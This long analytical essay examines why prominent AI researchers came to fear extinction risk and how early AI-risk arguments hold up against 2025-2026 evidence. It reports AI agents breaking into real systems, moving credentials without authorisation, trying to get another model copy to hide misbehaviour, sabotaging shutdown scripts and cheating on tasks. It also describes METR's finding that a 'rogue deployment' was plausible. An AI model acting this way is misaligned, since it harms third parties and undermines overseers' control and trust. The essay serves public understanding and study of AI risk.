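Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and machines that drew many people into AI. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview, Kim asked what frightened him about recent systems. He said he had learned to program around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program. Getting such rigid machines to behave as fluidly as a mind seemed "infinitely far away". He had seen no reason why they could not match people in principle, but he did not worry because he thought it would take hundreds of years.

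Then computers beat the best players at chess and Go, learned to translate, and wrote poetry. Hofstadter called the collapse of his core beliefs traumatic. He still found nonsense in ChatGPT's answers, such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (if n is 1, the number is 4). But he thought machines might far surpass people in five years or twenty, though he admitted he had no way of knowing.

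Years before the interview, he had already told an audience at Google how much a program that composed in the style of Chopin had terrified him. Members of a music faculty had mistaken its work for real Chopin.

Hofstadter thought it conceivable that AI would destroy humanity, but he talked mostly about AI becoming as far beyond people as people are beyond cockroaches, which would make people insignificant. He did not discuss whether machines would have the wrong goals, so he is a convert to the first premise of the early arguments more than to the whole case.

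### Sorting the reasons

| | More capable systems | New arguments | Respected colleagues | Personal circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Faster progress in many areas | None he mentioned | None he mentioned | None he mentioned |
| Karnofsky | Not his main reason | Not his main reason | Experts turned out to have no rebuttal | Got to know people in the field |
| Hinton | PaLM and GPT-4 | Digital minds can share what they learn | None he mentioned | Age; leaving Google |
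| Bengio | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | The same comparison of brains and computers | Hinton's talk | Fear for his grandchild |
| Hofstadter | Go, translation, ChatGPT | None he mentioned | Cited an interview with Hinton | None he mentioned |

Four of the five named more capable AI systems as a main reason for changing their minds. They had set aside warnings about dangers that seemed distant, as the sound-judgement explanation predicts, and reacted when the danger seemed closer. None of the four needed a new argument about machines' goals. That suggests they had never had a good reply to the old ones, because someone confident that people could control a superintelligence would have had no reason to find ChatGPT frightening.

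Hinton and Bengio were also slow to notice that advanced AI might arrive sooner than expected. Deep learning's early successes led Krueger to shorten his forecast in 2012. Hinton and Bengio had helped produce that evidence, but they took another ten years to react to it. It should have prompted them to look at the arguments about AI risk again, though it was not enough to make anyone certain.

Self-interest may explain part of the delay. In an October 2026 open letter to researchers at AI companies, Bengio (2026) said he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved. He had also told himself that others would find a solution in time. For most of his career, human-level AI really did look remote, which gave him a good reason not to worry. Until ChatGPT came out, the evidence and his interests both supported that view,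 so even he may be unable to tell which one decided it.

People's memories of their own motives are unreliable. In his August 2023 essay, Bengio gave his old estimate as decades to centuries and held his new one with 90% confidence. The *FAQ*, written the same year, gave the old estimate as 20 to 100 years and the confidence as 95%. If his account of his own forecasts can vary this much within a year, his account of his motives in 2014 deserves even more caution. The emphasis on self-deception in 2026 also suited the letter it appeared in, which asked readers whether they were deceiving themselves.

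Colleagues probably had more influence than the table suggests, since few scientists would say they changed their minds because somebody famous did.

### The statement on extinction risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it. The newsletter Obsolete lists Hinton and Bengio as the lead signatories, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading AI companies.

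The sentence contained no argument, date or probability, so researchers could learn only who else was worried. That was useful in a field where many thought people who worried about AI risk were cranks. After May 2023, anyone who raised the subject at a conference could point out that two of the field's most cited scientists were worried too.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers before and after the statement, and their typical estimate of the danger and support for safety research changed little. The famous signatories therefore seem to have made the worry easier to express in public, but not much more common. This fits the explanation that status affected what researchers said more than what they believed.

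### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act as responsibly.

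Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time two senior people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within a decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, added that more senior employees at AI companies were more concerned. This was his impression, which an anonymous staff survey could test.

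Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* counted over 110 million views of Coxon's post. Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan for controlling the product it was trying to build. Some readers took his message as fear marketing before the company sold shares to the public, though that statement would have been an odd way to attract investors.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", joined OpenAI's board that week. He wrote that he expected people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence if they built one without better alignment. Chivers quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of this in the very near term (*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

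They had reason to speak because AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. However, ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) notes that people had switched off some of the guardrails.

Hubinger and Christiano had worried about AI for years, so their statements do not reflect a change of mind. Safety staff had become willing to talk more openly. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes this shift. Benton already held his beliefs and had left two weeks earlier, meaning to explain his decision at some point, but the resignation of a colleague, Coxon, made him want to say more right away.

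Bengio's open letter followed on 8 October. He urged people who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He argued that safety work there was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with releasing the next model. He acknowledged that staff had real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources.

That access is also the best argument against his advice. If everyone like Hubinger left, the people who remained might take less care, and the public would lose people who can describe a company from the inside. Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he had founded in Montreal that is trying to build safe AI, and he told his readers that it needed "people like you". In the same month, he and Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling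 for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026).

### People who stayed sceptical or grew less worried

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He saw the same systems as they did and has debated Bengio many times, but he did not change his mind. His main reason since 2022 has been that language models do not understand the physical world and cannot plan well, so they will not lead to human-level AI. He expects a different kind of machine to reach that level, with safeguards that its designers build into its objectives, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to work on such machines. He is not necessarily being stubborn, since an impressive chatbot is weak evidence to someone who thinks language models will not lead to human-level AI. But a sceptic who holds this view needs to say in advance what a language model would have to do to prove him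 wrong.

*The New Yorker* found an example of how difficult that is. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that computers would need another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years, before they could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the system was only associating objects with words and did not understand what it saw. He added that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong, and asked how one could decide.

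Ng still thought fears of extinction were overblown after ChatGPT came out. In late 2023 he described giving GPT-4 a command that would supposedly start a nuclear war, then asking it to cut carbon emissions and reminding it that people cause them. GPT-4 never used the command, however he worded the request. The test was sensible and counts against the crudest version of the paperclip story. But it covered only one model of modest ability in a made-up situation, and the break-ins of 2026 are evidence that later models will sometimes do serious things nobody asked for.

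Etzioni became less worried over time. He had co-written a paper on the problem in 1994, but he told *The New Yorker* that he now thought it was too remote to think about productively. He didn't rule out being wrong, and said "Show me the evidence." Like Hinton and Bengio, who became more worried, he based his level of concern on how soon he expected the danger to arrive.

Bengio has become more hopeful that researchers could build safe AI, given enough time. In January, Fortune (2026) described his plan for an AI with no goals of its own, which would only make honest predictions and could help oversee more dangerous systems. In his October letter, he said he had never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control. But he does not think the companies are allowing enough time, and two weeks before that letter, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*,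 he called uncontrolled AI an "unprecedented threat".

Famous converts are also a badly skewed sample. A researcher who read the arguments in 2023 and found them weak had little reason to write an essay about it, and reporters were unlikely to call. Nobody has followed a random group of researchers from before ChatGPT to the present and recorded who changed their minds, in which direction and why. Gates's interviews from early 2022 would be a good starting point for such a study, because they record what 97 researchers thought before ChatGPT's release.

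## How well the early arguments have held up

Ignoring the early arguments was a serious mistake only if they were important and at least partly right. Hinton and Bengio came to think they were, but the behaviour of AI systems is better evidence than a famous person's change of mind.

The table compares six of the early claims with evidence from 2025 and 2026. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the verdicts apply only to existing AI systems.

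| Claim | Early wording | What AI systems have done | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI within decades | Good (1965) thought an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" by 2000 | Solved famous open problems in mathematics, but failed many research tasks that take a person a few hours | Good's date was wrong; decades now look likelier than centuries |
| Self-improvement | Good (1965): "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" | Done a growing share of AI research, under human direction | Begun, with no explosion so far |
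| Goals independent of intelligence | Bostrom (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes" | Misbehaved despite great ability, and behaved better after some kinds of training | Right that ability does not guarantee good conduct |
| Resistance to shutdown | Omohundro (2008): a chess robot "will resist being turned off" | Got round restrictions, mostly while trying to finish a task | Partly right |
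| Difficulty of specifying goals | Wiener (1960): be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one you want | Understood requests well, but still cheated | Right about the problem, misleading about the form it would take |
| A sudden jump | Yudkowsky (2008): AI "might increase in intelligence extremely fast" | Improved quickly but fairly steadily | Not seen so far |

### General AI within decades

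Researchers who distrusted the dates in early AI forecasts were right. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, lists Good's forecast alongside failed ones by Simon, Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010.

More recently, most forecasters have made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry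 a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

Todd had a stake in the result, because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. But he scored his own forecasts too, and when he was wrong, he had also usually predicted slower progress than occurred. He expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

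These systems are still too uneven to count clearly as AGI, and Todd notes that AI has not yet had a large effect on economic output or employment. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts expect superintelligence as soon as 2027, but forecasts in this field have a poor record. It is safer to conclude that Brooks and Ng were wrong to talk in terms of centuries.

### AI that does AI research

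Good's intelligence explosion starts when machines take over designing machines. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less time than people worked, but by mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

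Success rates measure achievement better than running time does. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives OpenAI's November figures. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that OpenAI still considers people central to the work. People set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up very little of what the agents produce.

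Faster coding also speeds up research by less than one might expect. Suppose a project takes ten days, five of them spent on coding, and agents make the coding ten times faster. The project then takes five and a half days, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding could only double the speed. A reader made much the same point in response to an essay by Kwa, a researcher at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities.

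The whole development process seems to have sped up, not only the coding. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that an outside group found Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year earlier. But in an intelligence explosion each improvement would have to speed up the next, and one doubling cannot show that this is happening. Computing power has also grown, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from AI agents.

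It is also becoming harder to establish what the agents cannot do. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

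OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but writes that "we do not yet know" how to reach full self-improvement safely. Good identified nearly the same gap when he added his proviso about control.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. It is hard to refute but not very alarming by itself, because it doesn't address how likely a machine trained by people is to have bad goals. Some researchers think this is unlikely. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

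The best recent evidence on this question comes from attempts to improve models' conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic experimented on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AIs behaving well. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits.

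This fits Bostrom's thesis, since the models' conduct depended on their training and not only on their intelligence. It also gives some reason for hope that he did not offer, because good conduct carried over to situations the training had not covered. However, a developer who used the last method and checked only the test score would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

Nobody knows whether the better methods would work on a much more capable system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limit of its assessment, the possibility that models' capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

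### Agents that get round restrictions

Omohundro predicted that his chess robot would also "try to break into other machines" if its designers took no special precautions. AI agents have now done this, but what they were doing at the time matters.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. A model that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise and attacks it may simply be confused. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later backed away from that letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus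 Anthropic* (2026).

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a mistaken connection cannot explain what happened there. They asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The testers had also switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, so the result does not show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

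OpenAI's agents have overstepped in similar ways. When a user asked one to keep an automated process running, it found stored login credentials and moved them between machines without the user's authorisation. OpenAI has also reported that agents tried to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

The most direct tests of whether AI models resist shutdown date from 2025. Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave language models mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models, above all OpenAI's o3, often altered the shutdown script so they could continue, and o3 sometimes did so even when told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment and found that the sabotage stopped once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

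So the models were probably putting the task ahead of an unclear instruction. That is much less sinister than a fear of death, but Omohundro's argument never required one. His robot resists being switched off because it cannot play chess while it is off. He also allowed that designers could counteract such drives, and in DeepMind's version a clear instruction was enough to do so. Nobody knows whether that would work for a machine with longer plans.

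For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR looked for signs of more ambitious behaviour in AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Such a deployment would still have to survive once somebody noticed it.

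### Understanding a wish and carrying it out

The early writers illustrated the problem of goals with machines that take orders too literally, such as Wiener's bottle factory and Bostrom's paperclip maker. They did not foresee systems that would learn from a vast amount of human writing before anyone gave them a task. Language models understand ordinary requests far better than many readers of the early texts expected. A current model running Wiener's factory, for example, would very likely ask how many bottles the customers had ordered. METR found, however, that Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks.

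Defenders of the early arguments reply that understanding what people want was never the difficulty, and the texts support them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a machine that pursues the goal of making people happy by putting electrodes in their brains. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," he wrote. It would do it anyway, because its goal was to make people happy, not to do what its programmers meant.

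Matthew Barnett offered a more careful criticism in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023). He accepted that the early writers expected a superintelligence to understand human values. But they also thought it would be extremely hard to give a machine a usable statement of those values to aim at. Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to providing one, because it could judge most outcomes roughly as a sensible person would. If he is right, one part of the problem has turned out easier than they expected. Developers still have to make a system act on those judgements when something else would earn it a better score.

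AI companies have not fully stopped their agents from cheating. In METR's study of four companies, 16% of agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating, according to a summary of the findings in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026).

Wiener's advice to check the purpose put into the machine is still good, but harder to follow than he suggested. A developer can now state the purpose in plain English and have the machine understand it. But training rewards whatever the developer can measure, and the machine may learn to pursue that instead.

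### A jump or a steep climb

AI has improved very quickly, but mostly along a trend that people could follow. METR judged Mythos 5 a "roughly on-trend" advance. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about METR's measure of how long a task AI can handle, estimates that this length is growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. At the newer rate, AI that can handle three-hour tasks would be followed two years later by AI that can handle 300-hour tasks, compared with 27-hour tasks at the older rate. The essay forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

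Such steady growth can still surprise people. Todd admits he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who saw AI gain two points on FrontierMath and expected two more the next year would have been badly wrong.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected AI progress to jump when machines became better than people at AI research. That has not happened yet, so the smooth record to date is only weak evidence against such a jump. Adamczewski found in 2019 that the newer arguments for AI risk depend less on a jump.

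### Low risk from limited machines

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low". It had previously called the risk "very low", according to a news report carried by Webull. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

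The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although METR says the company's feedback led to only minor changes. METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in an earlier review in May, agreeing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research but finding Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

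These reviews are good evidence that the models of mid-2026 could not wipe out humanity, but they are much less reassuring about later models. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, every improvement in capability weakens that protection, and the early writers were worried about what happens when it is gone.

### The sceptics' case now

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have developed the fullest alternative to the early arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because companies have to turn new methods into products and people and institutions have to learn to use them, which takes longest where mistakes are dangerous. They also think the power people give a machine matters more than its intelligence. They argue that no sensible organisation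 would put a machine like the paperclip maker in charge of anything important, because it would have failed early trials in smaller jobs.

The lack of a large economic effect so far supports them. But AI research, where self-improvement would happen, has few of the barriers that slow adoption elsewhere. In under three months, OpenAI's agents went from running for fewer hours than its researchers worked to running for three times as many hours as the researchers. In July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It had evidently given them a lot of access before they had proved reliable.

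In a 2023 *Noema* essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ask how a superintelligence could cause human extinction. They say that one species usually wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment, and that none of these applies to AI, which relies on people for its electricity, chips and cables. In their view, a superintelligence would have as much reason to preserve humanity as we have to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. They add that it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and that people could intervene at every major step towards one.

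This is a strong argument against sudden extinction and still holds in 2026, because AI could not keep its power stations and chip factories running without people. The argument is weaker against a permanent loss of control, because a machine that depends on human workers has a reason to keep them alive but not to obey them. Richards and colleagues recognise that it might also manipulate people into building what it needs. They recommend teaching people to spot manipulation, as companies already train staff to spot phishing emails, but a superintelligence would presumably be much better at manipulating people than a scammer is.

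OpenAI's experience also provides some evidence about whether people would intervene in time. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. This was a real intervention, but it came after the harm. In August, OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra, a model it suspected had critical hacking abilities. The computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to work on other models.

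Richards and colleagues also compare the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. The comparison is fair to anyone who would act on a one-in-a-billion chance, but it does not fit the typical AI researcher's estimate of 5%, since people routinely insure against less likely disasters.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, is more dismissive. After Anthropic employees warned in September 2026 about extinction, he responded with *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and that making language models bigger will not supply the many technical innovations still missing. He called self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details. He blamed the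 Hugging Face attack on reckless experimenters, and compared them to people who send experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway hoping one will finish the course before it crashes.

Negligence explains much of what went wrong in these tests, and none of the incidents required a superintelligence. But Newport does not say what result would change his mind about language models, and he dismisses self-improvement without addressing the research that agents already do at OpenAI. He also thinks the companies are too committed to their goal to behave responsibly, and wants outsiders to intervene.

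## What the delay cost

METR judged the risk from mid-2026 models to be low, so the delay has not yet led to a catastrophe. But it may have left the world less prepared. With an earlier start, researchers might know more, governments might have stronger plans, and the people working on AI risk might have a wider range of views.

### If researchers had started in 2005

Any estimate of the loss needs a specific alternative to compare against. Suppose mainstream researchers had done in 2005 what some of them began to do around 2016. A leading conference holds a workshop on controlling very capable machines, respected professors publish problems that students can work on, and a funder pays a few dozen people to study them. Most of the field continues to work on speech recognition and computer vision. Suppose also, for the moment, that AI advances at the pace it actually did.

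Mainstream researchers who had taken up AI risk around 2005 would have had less to build on than those who did so later. Good's paper had been out for forty years, but Omohundro's paper, Bostrom's book and the success of deep learning were all still to come.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if researchers had taken the early arguments seriously, so the evidence is better for some costs than for others. A cost is "documented" if records show it directly, "plausible" if there is evidence for the main steps, and "speculative" if the claim depends mostly on guesses about what people would have done.

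### People, money and papers

In 2014 two organisations, MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, did almost all the work on AI safety. They spent $1.75 million between them that year, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Spending across the field then roughly doubled each year, to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. By then more than 50 organisations had some safety programme, but most of the programmes were tiny. At the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows, Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each.

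Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, now spends far more than that on its own. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. At the rate expected for 2026, Coefficient Giving would commit the whole field's 2014 budget in less than a day. The comparison is loose, because some of these grants run for several years and the early figures cover one year's spending.

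The number of people working on the problem is harder to count, but it was perhaps 30 in 2015. Rough estimates from organisations' staff pages suggest about 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, of whom some 600 did technical research. These estimates leave out many people at universities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) gives a much looser count, based on twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. The count includes 9,634 people whose relevant papers all used the vocabulary of safety and none of the vocabulary of ethics, though most had written only one such paper.

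The share of published research that counts as AI safety depends just as heavily on definitions. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses a language model to sort every paper that the three main machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 onwards, based on title and abstract. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a similar method on ten conferences, including some on language processing and ethics. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* applies a very broad definition of safety to AI research of all kinds, and finds about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023.

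| Measure | Early figure | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $1.75 million, whole field (2014) | Over $1 billion, one funder (2026, expected) |
| People working full time | About 30 (2015) | About 1,100 (2025) |
| Share of papers at three machine learning conferences | 0.3% (2019) | 8.3% (2026, two of the three conferences) |
| Share of papers at ten conferences (Silva) | 0.5% (2020) | 6.4% (2025) |
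| Share of all AI research, broad definition (ETO) | | About 2% (2018–2023) |

The 0.3% in 2019 amounts to nine papers. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had been available to everyone in the field for three years by then, so 2016 is too early a starting date for the main conferences. Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggested several reasons, including the subject's association with science fiction and computer scientists' habit of writing only about the benefits of their work.

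Another of their reasons is that most research that might help prevent extinction also helps with smaller problems, so researchers usually present it as work on those problems. This makes the early counts look too low. The funding figures for 2014 to 2016 also leave out mainstream work on verification (methods of proving that a program does what it should). Some useful research was therefore going on without anyone calling it AI safety.

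The share of safety papers rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT came out. This suggests that researchers respond more to capable systems than to arguments, and that a field founded in 2005 might have stayed small for many years.

Very few people worked on AI risk before 2016. The shortage may still matter, since Coefficient Giving now reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and points out that organisations need time to hire and plan however much money they have. Newcomers are plentiful, with over 2,000 expected to finish research fellowships in 2026, but few people have fifteen years' experience, and funding cannot quickly change that.

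### Which techniques could have come sooner

Formal work on shutdown is the strongest candidate for earlier discovery. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley analysed a robot that does not know what its owner wants. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot is considering a plan equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the owner. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the owner will approve the plan if it is good and switch the robot off if it is bad, so waiting is worth 5 on average. A robot that is unsure of its goal therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch, unlike Russell's coffee-fetching robot, which was certain of its goal.

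If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 5 − 8*e*, and the robot does better to ignore the owner once *e* is above 3/8. A robot that is certain of the plan's value gains nothing by waiting. The calculation uses only the theory of how much information is worth to a decision-maker, which was available in the 1960s, so researchers could have done it without deep learning.

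Other formal work could also have started before 2010. When the White House asked for advice on AI in 2016, Bostrom's institute recommended four research topics that it called "shovel ready" (reproduced in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, 2016). For reward hacking, it cited a 2011 paper by Ring and Orseau. For stopping a machine that has an incentive to continue, it cited a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong, which showed that Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method dating from 1989, does not teach a machine to avoid interruption.

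Learning from human preferences is a less clear case. Instead of writing down a goal, people compare two examples of a machine's behaviour and say which is better. The machine's designers then fit a score *r* to each example so that the chance of a person preferring A to B is

e<sup>r(A)</sup> / (e<sup>r(A)</sup> + e<sup>r(B)</sup>).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should choose A about 73% of the time. The system then learns to behave in ways that score well. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify but easy to recognise.

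The formula dates from 1952, and mainstream researchers had already worked on related methods without any concern about extinction. Andrew Ng and Russell published a paper in 2000 on working out an agent's goal from its behaviour. Around 2009, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone trained programs to play Tetris using a person's approval as the reward. Deep learning later made the idea work on hard tasks.

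Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, depends most on having the right networks to examine. Nobody could study the inside of a large language model before one existed, though researchers did extract rules from small networks in the 1990s, and Bengio co-wrote a 2009 paper on visualising what the units of a deep network respond to.

The same is true of most current safety research. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, interpretability is the largest of 17 areas, with 657 of 2,328 papers. Interpretability, training methods, adversarial attacks, red-teaming (attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and safeguards together account for 81% of the papers. Much of this work needs modern networks. More abstract research rarely appears at machine learning conferences, so the 81% somewhat overstates these areas' share of all safety research.

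The delay may therefore have held back a few techniques, mainly theoretical ones. Whether today's models would be noticeably safer without the delay is speculative. DeepMind's researchers used clearer instructions, and none of this theory, to stop a language model from sabotaging its own shutdown.

### Thirty researchers, eleven years earlier

A simple calculation shows how much effort an earlier start might have added. If 30 people began work in 2016 and their number grew by 40% a year, there would be about 620 in 2025, which is close to the estimate for technical researchers. The table compares this with two scenarios in which the 30 people start in 2005 instead. All the growth rates are illustrative.

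| | Researchers in 2016 | Researchers in 2025 | Total researcher-years, 2005–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in 2016 | 30 | 620 | 2,090 |
| Start in 2005, no growth until 2016 | 30 | 620 | 2,420 |
| Start in 2005, 10% growth a year until 2016 | 86 | 1,770 | 6,530 |

If the early group never grows, eleven extra years add only 330 researcher-years, or 16%. If it grows slowly, the total triples, but only about an eighth of the extra effort takes place before 2016. Nearly all the benefit comes from having 86 people ready to train others when deep learning takes off. This assumes that the larger group can keep growing at 40%. If jobs or money had limited its growth, the gain would have been much smaller.

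Three times as many researcher-years would produce less than three times as much progress, because the easiest results usually come first and two groups may make the same discovery. If every doubling of total effort brings an equal amount of progress, tripling it brings about 1.6 times as much progress as doubling it. A year of work in 2006 also differs from a year of work in 2024, when a researcher could test an idea on a capable model in an afternoon. But some research has to happen in sequence, so hiring more people in 2025 cannot fully replace ten years of thinking.

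### What governments heard

In September 2016 a panel of 17 experts, led by Stone and including Brooks and Etzioni, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first report of Stanford's AI100 study. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", and noted that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own. This finding was correct about imminent danger in 2016. The panel also recommended more government expertise in AI and more research on fairness, security and privacy.

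Meanwhile, the White House had asked for public comments and received 161. AAAI told it that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that nobody should curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat". The Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI said that superhuman AI was decades away and might never arrive. MIRI also quotes the US Chamber of Commerce as saying that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient, an argument close to Samuel's reply to Wiener.

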